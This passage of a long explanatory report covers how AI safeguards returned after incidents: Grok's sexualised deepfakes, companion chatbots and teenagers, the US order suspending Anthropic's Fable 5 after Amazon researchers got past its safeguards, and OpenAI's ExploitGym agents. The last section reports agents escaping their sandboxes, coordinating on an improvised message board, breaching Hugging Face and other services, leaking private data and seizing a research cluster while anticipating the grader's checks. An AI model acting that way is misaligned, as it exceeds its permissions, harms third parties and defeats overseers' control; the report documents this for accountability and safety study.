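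Ofcom also obtained more from xAI than the law clearly let it demand. In October, Ofcom reported that the company, renamed SpaceXAI after Musk's SpaceX bought it, had stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing or making pornographic images in the standalone app. This is another block by country, but it is better at keeping pornography away from British children, which is its purpose, than it would be at protecting the people in the pictures.

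The European Commission is investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act. On 3 December, almost a year after the first complaints, Vergnolle still considered the outcome open. She sees the case as a test of the whole law because hardly anyone disputes that child abuse images are illegal. She also notes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the law less.

Elsewhere, some bodies moved sooner:

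- A court in Amsterdam issued an order on 26 March with a penalty for each day of non-compliance, according to Clubic. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, had tested Grok on 9 March.
- Canada's privacy commissioner published preliminary findings shortly before SpaceX's stock market listing. They concluded that xAI might have broken federal law by not building in protection from the start, and the commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.
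- French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. This is a suspicion and not a finding.

Private lawsuits began in January, when Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over images of herself. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports a class action in March. Claimants have since alleged that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails" and trained Grok on child abuse images. No court has established these allegations. xAI has sued several Grok users, placing responsibility on the people who typed the requests.

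In May SpaceX told investors that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal claims, including those over Grok. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion after buying xAI, so the reserve is about 0.04% of its value.

### The EU ban of 2 December 2026

The scandal's most lasting legal result is a change to the EU's AI Act. Member states and the European Parliament were already revising the act when the images appeared, and they used the revision to ban the practice explicitly. The change became law on 27 July and gave companies until 2 December to comply. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit and intimate images of people without their consent. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* sets out what the negotiators agreed to prohibit:

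1. selling a system in the EU for the purpose of making such images;
2. selling a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent them;
3. using a system to make them.

The first rule targets apps that advertise undressing. The second matters more for Grok, a general chatbot with a weak filter, because it turns a safeguard that xAI could adopt or drop into a legal duty. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

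Much depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted. In March, Parliament had wanted to exempt systems with "effective" safety measures, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A filter that stops most requests but can be bypassed with a veiled description might not count as effective but still count as reasonable. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services.

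Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing one. Her objection has force, since the Digital Services Act already applied to X when Grok began posting the images. But that act regulates platforms, while the new ban also covers developers that do not run a social network. The revision that added the ban after the Grok scandal also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and border control, which had no such scandal behind them, to December 2027 or later.

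### Why the pressure worked only in part

The incident did bring restrictions back, which fits the reply in section 1, but the conditions for restoring them were unusually good. Anyone could see and count the images on X, and those of children were plainly illegal. Restrictions came soonest where outsiders could see the results. The abuse lasted longer in the standalone app, where reporters had to run their own tests or search for shared links. A safeguard would probably return even more slowly if the harm were private or people disagreed about it.

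None of the four obstacles in section 1 explains much of the delay. xAI hosted the model, its leading rivals were stricter, and a few weeks is too short for much dependence to form. xAI seems to have been reluctant to restrict the feature, since Musk defended it at first. Bad publicity pushes a company to change when it hurts the company, but xAI was selling subscriptions to the feature at the height of the outcry.

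Like downloaded weights, the images cannot be recalled. X can delete a post but not the copies that people saved. Platforms find abuse images automatically by comparing uploads with lists of known ones, and a new Grok image is not on any list until somebody identifies it. Some users had asked Grok to alter ordinary photographs of children whom the police already knew as victims of sexual abuse, so those children now have to deal with new images as well as the old ones.

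## Companion chatbots and teenagers: restrictions after deaths and lawsuits

Outsiders could count Grok's images because the chatbot posted them publicly, but conversations with a companion chatbot (an AI system that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character) are private. The worst harms to teenagers became public mainly because parents sued. Three providers, Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI, restricted their chatbots under this sort of pressure. Most of the restrictions were new rather than restored, because the companies had launched without these safeguards.

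### Replika removed a feature and returned it to earlier users

Replika, an app from the San Francisco company Luka, lets users set up an avatar as a friend, mentor or partner. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against Luka. It found concrete risks for minors, partly because the chatbot gave answers that conflicted with the protection owed to children and vulnerable people. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the order followed a series of press reports, and the app had no age verification although Luka aimed it at people over 17.

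The Garante temporarily limited Luka's processing of the personal data of users in Italy, with immediate effect. It could act at once because data protection law already applied to chatbots. That month Replika also stopped engaging in erotic role-play, including with users outside Italy. The order probably influenced that decision but cannot fully explain it, because a limit on Italian data did not require a worldwide change to the product.

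In March, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before the change. Because they were attached to their old companions, they got a looser version than newcomers did, much as GPT-4o's paying users later did. But a user's age can't be determined from the date they joined. The Garante was less worried about adults' erotic role-play with chatbots than about the lack of a way to tell adults from children, and neither removing nor restoring the feature provided one.

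The Garante did not reach a final decision until April 2025, when it concluded that the violations it had alleged in 2023 had occurred, according to the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities. It fined Luka €5 million and opened a second inquiry into how the company had trained its model. A legal challenge to the decision was pending when the Garante announced the fine.

### Character.AI took 13 months to end open-ended chat for teenagers

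Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide seven months earlier, after developing a deep relationship with the site's chatbots, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). The suit alleged that the company did not tell his mother or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

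Character.AI responded the same day with narrow changes to block sexual conversations between minors and its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Futurism reporters then found that minors could still reach characters that groomed users, according to the site's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. Other families sued, and the company added parental controls and stricter filters. A judge rejected its attempt to have Garcia's case dismissed on free-speech grounds.

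On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day, then lower the limit until the ban took full effect on 25 November, and would add a new system for checking ages. Australia's eSafety Commissioner gives the same date for the start of the ban. On 25 November the company also launched Stories, in which teenagers steer a guided plot by choosing between options (Engadget, *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*).

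The time to restore was therefore about 13 months from the first lawsuit, which made the death widely known, and about 20 months from the death. The company ran the service, so it could have imposed the ban at any point in that period. Its chief executive hoped the move would raise standards at other companies, and a larger competitor did follow. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a revised version with more parental control, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. Meta had faced its own scandal in 2025, when a leaked document showed that its rules allowed "sensual" conversations with minors.

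The ban also took away something that many teenagers valued. Researchers analysed 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official online community and found that 59% of these users had made their own characters, according to Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* Some used a familiar book character for comfort, and one wrote a three-volume saga through the chats. Although these users were attached to the service, Character.AI kept the ban, whereas OpenAI reversed its decision on GPT-4o for its subscribers. The teenagers probably brought in less money than those subscribers, and defending their access would have looked bad while families were suing.

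### The ban depends on a new owner

The ban lasted through its first year, but the company may not survive the second. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI filed on 12 October 2026 and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company had settled Garcia's case and four others in January, but Kentucky and Pennsylvania had since sued it. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

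On 2 December the company chose a buyer for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for less than three weeks. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the buyer as committed to the existing safety standards and says that it will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

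The exclusion of minors' accounts followed objections from state attorneys general. In October, 40 of them asked the court to protect children in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They had tried and failed to negotiate changes with the company before the bankruptcy. They wanted the buyer to verify ages effectively, limit minors' conversations and provide measures for users in crisis, according to UA.News' *40 US state attorneys general demand data protections from Character.AI*. By November the group had grown to 42.

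The company's database held chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026). A child who had claimed to be an adult would not be counted among those minors, so that child's chats could still go to the buyer. The attorneys general also warned that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy. Similarly, a new owner could change the chat ban if it remains only a company policy.

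### OpenAI restricted teenagers and promised adults more freedom

OpenAI responded faster to its first lawsuit of this kind. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods. In September OpenAI added parental controls, which let parents link their account to their teenager's and receive a warning if the teenager seems to be in danger.

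On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and let verified adults generate erotica from December. The company had tightened its rules after mental health problems linked to ChatGPT became known. The relaxation depended on age checks, which were supposed to keep teenagers under the stricter rules.

OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again on 9 March without giving a new date, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). It then put the plan on indefinite hold. In September, a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), reported that there was still no date and that the limits on erotic content still applied.

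OpenAI's stated reason was that it wanted to concentrate on other products. Thubron adds in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that investors were uneasy after the Grok scandal and that some executives had objected. One opponent, Ryan Beiermeister, later lost her job. OpenAI linked her dismissal to a sex discrimination case, and she denies the allegation.

Inaccurate age prediction was also an obstacle. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had been classifying minors as adults 12% of the time. At that rate, 120,000 of every million teenagers on ChatGPT could have reached the erotic chats. A stricter system would misclassify more adults, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports that adults were already complaining that ChatGPT had classified them as teenagers.

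In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a default mode for under-18s that refuses role-play. In the autumn it limited what teenagers can learn about weapons and security systems, even when a question "appears harmless", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. For users of every age, it also restricted detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks. Altman had earlier apologised for OpenAI not alerting the police to alarming chat logs connected with a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

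### What testers found when they posed as teenagers

Before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen ChatGPT accounts with teenagers' ages, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as young people in crisis. The chatbot reliably refused sexual role-play and romance, and its answers to users in crisis had improved, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). But it still behaved like a friend. When a tester wrote that their other friends thought they talked to the chatbot too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

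Parents rarely received warnings. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one in alerting parents, keeping its distance from users, and helping with learning instead of doing the homework (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). OpenAI objected to the testing method, pointing out that a link between two accounts takes several hours to become active.

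A second test mostly avoids that objection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studied Grok's images and has since replaced "Hate" in its name with "Harm", set up four teenage accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. It left them alone for at least a day. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes what followed between 13 and 16 October 2026:

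- Researchers put the same 30 questions to each account, divided equally among eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.
- They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%.
- They spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 safe answers, often presenting the question as homework or fiction, and got a harmful answer in 49 of those cases too. That made 98 of 120, or 82%.
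- The British and Irish parents received warnings within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, and no parent heard anything about eating disorders.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, and argued that testers do not apply this method consistently across AI products. The researchers also asked deliberately hard questions and were persistent, so 82% is not the chance that an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. The alerts are easier to judge because testers only have to check whether they arrive. Common Sense Media received one in September on an older, paid account with a long history of sensitive chats. Brinsa reports that the group also found that new accounts could discuss suicide for up to an hour without triggering an alert. This suggests that the system works best for teenagers OpenAI has observed for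 weeks, and poorly for those who open an account when they are already in distress.

Neither test measured whether a child can get past the age limit by lying, because every account declared a teenager's age. The best estimate of that is still OpenAI's internal figure of 12%. Evidence about Character.AI is thinner. Kentucky's lawsuit quotes chats from 2025 in which characters encouraged users to starve or harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce such responses in October 2026 but could not. One reporter's attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the company's claim to have improved.

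### From company policy to legal duty

California was among the first states to turn some of these restrictions into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that offer such chatbots in California must:

1. tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
2. have a published procedure for handling suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services;
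3. remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them;
4. report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Qazinform lists chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut that take effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, an article on a small news site, that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over ChatGPT's conduct towards minors, and that Texas then filed its own suit.

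Federal law does not specifically require companies to test chatbots for harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out. The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm. It argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments that no longer suit their business.

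A legal duty is harder to relax than a company's own policy. OpenAI can change its teenage mode overnight, but only California's legislature can amend SB 243, by a public vote and with either the governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto. People outside the company can enforce the law. It applies to whoever runs the service, so Smirks and Pangs would take on the duty along with Character.AI's app, whatever happens to the old policies. It also binds competitors, so no company has to restore a safeguard alone.

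However, SB 243 requires much less than Character.AI did voluntarily. It does not ban open-ended chat with minors, so the law would not stop a new owner from reopening it. Its duties towards children apply only to users the company knows are minors, which gives the company little reason to find out. Legislatures can also postpone duties, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI. Teenagers may also move to apps with fewer safeguards. Character.AI had come to rely more on open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, which small competitors can also build on.

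### Do incidents restore more than one safeguard?

| Restriction | What prompted it | Delay | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, erotic role-play | Press reports and the Garante's order | Within the same month | Returned to earlier users in March 2023 |
| Character.AI, open-ended chat for minors | Lawsuits, and pressure from regulators and parents | 13 months from the first suit | In force, with the app being sold |
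| OpenAI, parental controls | The Raine lawsuit | About a month | In force, but alerts often failed in tests |
| OpenAI, weapons information for teenagers | Came after a lawsuit and the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Months | Too recent to judge |

All four restrictions followed an incident or public criticism, which supports the view that incidents bring safeguards back. The effects sometimes went beyond the original harm. Character.AI eventually banned a whole kind of conversation, and the Grok scandal made OpenAI's investors nervous about a feature unrelated to photo editing.

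But the first response was usually narrow. Character.AI initially blocked sexual conversations, although the lawsuit was also about a boy's emotional dependence and suicidal thoughts. The broader ban came a year later, after cases involving several more families. OpenAI added protections for teenagers and within weeks promised to loosen the limits for adults, although users and mental health experts had been warning that chatbots contributed to delusions and isolation among adults too. Its limits on weapons came after a shooting, although the risk was foreseeable.

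The narrower reading therefore fits better, at least for the first months. Character.AI seems to have moved from a narrow fix to a broad one because mounting lawsuits and investigations threatened the whole business. That pressure builds slowly when the harm is private. At Character.AI it took 13 months, not counting the seven between Sewell Setzer's death and the lawsuit.

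## Claude Fable 5: access cut off and restored within weeks

Character.AI took 13 months after the first lawsuit to end open-ended chat for teenagers. By contrast, in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two newest models about a day after a warning about one of them. The government lifted the order 18 days later. This emergency measure was a restriction rather than a relaxation, so the case shows how fast a government can restrict a hosted model and how long the restriction lasted.

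Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public, and only its extra safeguards kept users from Mythos's hacking abilities. These safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

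### From a phone call to a shutdown

The sequence below comes mostly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

- On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.
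- On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

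Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

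### Export controls as an emergency power

Export controls require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The government usually sets them by publishing a rule and inviting comments. To act faster, the Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence for particular transactions. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

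Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This is how the order applied to Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick cited one power that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that covers items that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

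Both justifications were weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Someone who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer, not the model itself. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. The concern about particular countries also did not explain a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

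The department might have answered that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, since the department has said that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

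Lutnick wrote that the order applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026), and he did not say what Anthropic had to do to get it lifted. On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to ask him for the criteria, the timetable and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

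### Did the risk justify the order?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass could make "a cyber weapon" work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had shown a "lack of seriousness". An official added that the government did not see other companies' models as comparable threats, because none matched Mythos.

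Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave nobody any ability specific to Mythos. In tests Anthropic ran after the order, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company warned that if the government recalled models over findings like this, no leading developer could release anything new.

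Some outside specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to the Amazon report, which she had read after receiving it from Anthropic. Two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to rescind it. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 cybersecurity professionals had signed the letter by 15 June. They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while adversaries kept advancing.

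The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The officials may have been more worried about what a better technique could obtain from such a capable model, and on that the evidence is less clear. Before launch, testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one. That is a reason for concern about any very capable hosted model, and it applied equally on 12 June and on 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the order.

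The government could also have asked for less. Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so it could comply only by withdrawing the models. The source who complained to Axios said the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". A voluntary pause of a week or two might have satisfied both sides, but neither has said publicly that it offered one.

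### What changed before the order ended

The government reopened access in stages.

| Who | What they got back | When |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 US companies and federal agencies, with their foreign employees | Mythos 5 | 26 June |
| Users worldwide | Fable 5, on Anthropic's own services | 1 July |
| Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services | Fable 5 | Soon after 1 July |
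| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion on 2 July |

The more dangerous version came back before the one with stronger safeguards. That makes sense if the aim was to control who used the model, because the government could vet 100 organisations but not the general public. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners, according to a letter quoted in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*.

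Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which makes Fable less useful to the defenders who had asked for its return. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable's performance had got worse. The stricter classifier could explain this, but nobody has shown that it does.

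Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards. Anthropic says they found both the old and the new ones "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts did not think the filters it had acted against were weak.

Anthropic also made promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three from Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on release standards, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

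Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed scale has four criteria:

1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools allow;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
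4. how easily other people could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since company officials themselves had called the technique relatively simple. A shared scale would have let the two sides argue about the same things, though it would not have ended the dispute.

Lutnick announced on X that the restrictions had been lifted and wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government". The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Anthropic thanked its partners, maintained that the reported technique involved only routine defensive work, and called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

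Critics objected more to the method than to the outcome. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the restrictions but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode (quoted in Johnson, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

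### The cost of the shutdown

The clearest harm was to foreign users and the people who worked with them. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that offer days later. Legion, a Californian legal software company that employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

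That claim should be given somewhat less weight, because Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Legion mainly argued that it would lose ground to competitors. Some companies probably did have sudden breakdowns. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned companies whose systems switch automatically to the newest model. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly but gives no figure.

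The pressure to end the cutoff came more from investors' and officials' fears about what would follow. Venture capitalists and technology executives warned that Chinese developers of cheap open models would catch up in the meantime. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that investors would worry about a government that could turn off its products at will. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

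OpenAI faced a milder version of the same restriction. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners on 26 June, while objecting that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI opened the model to everyone about two weeks later.

Neither restriction lasted three weeks, although no court or legislature had intervened. Lutnick's order ended in 18 days although it had no expiry date, while the telehealth exemption has lasted since 2020 despite having one. Both outcomes depended on who wanted the measure to end. If the government had been right about Fable, the same pressure to end the order would have worked against a justified restriction. Some protection remained, since Fable came back with a stricter filter and Anthropic had taken on new duties.

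### If the weights had been public

Lutnick's order worked within five hours because one company controlled all access to the models. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the order arrived. Copies of WizardLM-2 had spread within hours. An "is informed" letter also binds only the company that receives it. The department could have written to each American firm that hosted a copy, but a foreign laboratory running the model on its own computers would have had no reason to stop.

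The legal power to cut off access might also have disappeared. Export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption even for a hosted model. The exemption would fit published weights much better. A Biden administration rule would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

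If Fable's weights had been published, the new classifier would not have protected copies on other people's computers. Mythos's weights would in effect have been public too, because the two share the same underlying model, and the government could no longer have limited Mythos to 100 vetted organisations. The order could still have stopped Anthropic from offering the model or releasing improved versions.

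Even when a model is hosted, an order like this delays access to its abilities only for a limited time. Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, was one of the models that matched Fable on Amazon's findings, and Lutnick could not switch it off. The four House members had asked him whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted. In the commentary *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) assumes that other leading models are no more than a few months behind.

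## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach: safeguards put back after an incident

Lutnick's order against Fable was about what outsiders might do with a powerful model. In July 2026, less than two weeks after Fable came back, OpenAI's own models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had run the test without most of the protections it uses on its public models. It spent the next four months restoring safeguards, and while it was doing so, in September, another model escaped.

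### What OpenAI left out of the test

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In it, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own) have to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran without the instructions, filters and automatic review of actions that apply to OpenAI's products. OpenAI also has monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but they did not cover this evaluation.

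OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company reduced the safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". A model that refuses to attack a program scores zero whether or not it could have succeeded, so a test with every refusal in place could make a dangerous model look safe. The agents were also supposed to stay inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI had tested beforehand. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company saved its closest monitoring for work it considered riskier, mainly its leading training runs and the models its employees used.

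This reasoning justifies switching off the filters but not leaving out the monitors. A monitor that only watches does not lower a model's score, so OpenAI relaxed more than the test required. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight while investigating the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well they work. OpenAI also found that its usual ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it during ExploitGym.

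### Warnings in May, a breach in July

The agents' isolation had failed before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. At about that time, a team inside OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised to exchange information. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand how much these observations mattered. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about, finished rebuilding the affected system by 8 July and restarted the evaluations. Agents regained internet access the same day. The company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

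Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents looking for answers elsewhere broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Most agents already had the hidden answer by then, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

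Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An internal alert led OpenAI to start its own investigation on 19 July, and the company publicly took responsibility two days later. By then, the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

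Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials. But some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can take back any copies that other people made while it was public.

### Four months of repairs

- In late July OpenAI stopped the research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided for each kind of work whether to restart it.
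- On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had "critical" hacking abilities. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the training that uses reward signals, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.
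- On 28 August it restarted that run, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while still holding back some smaller experiments.
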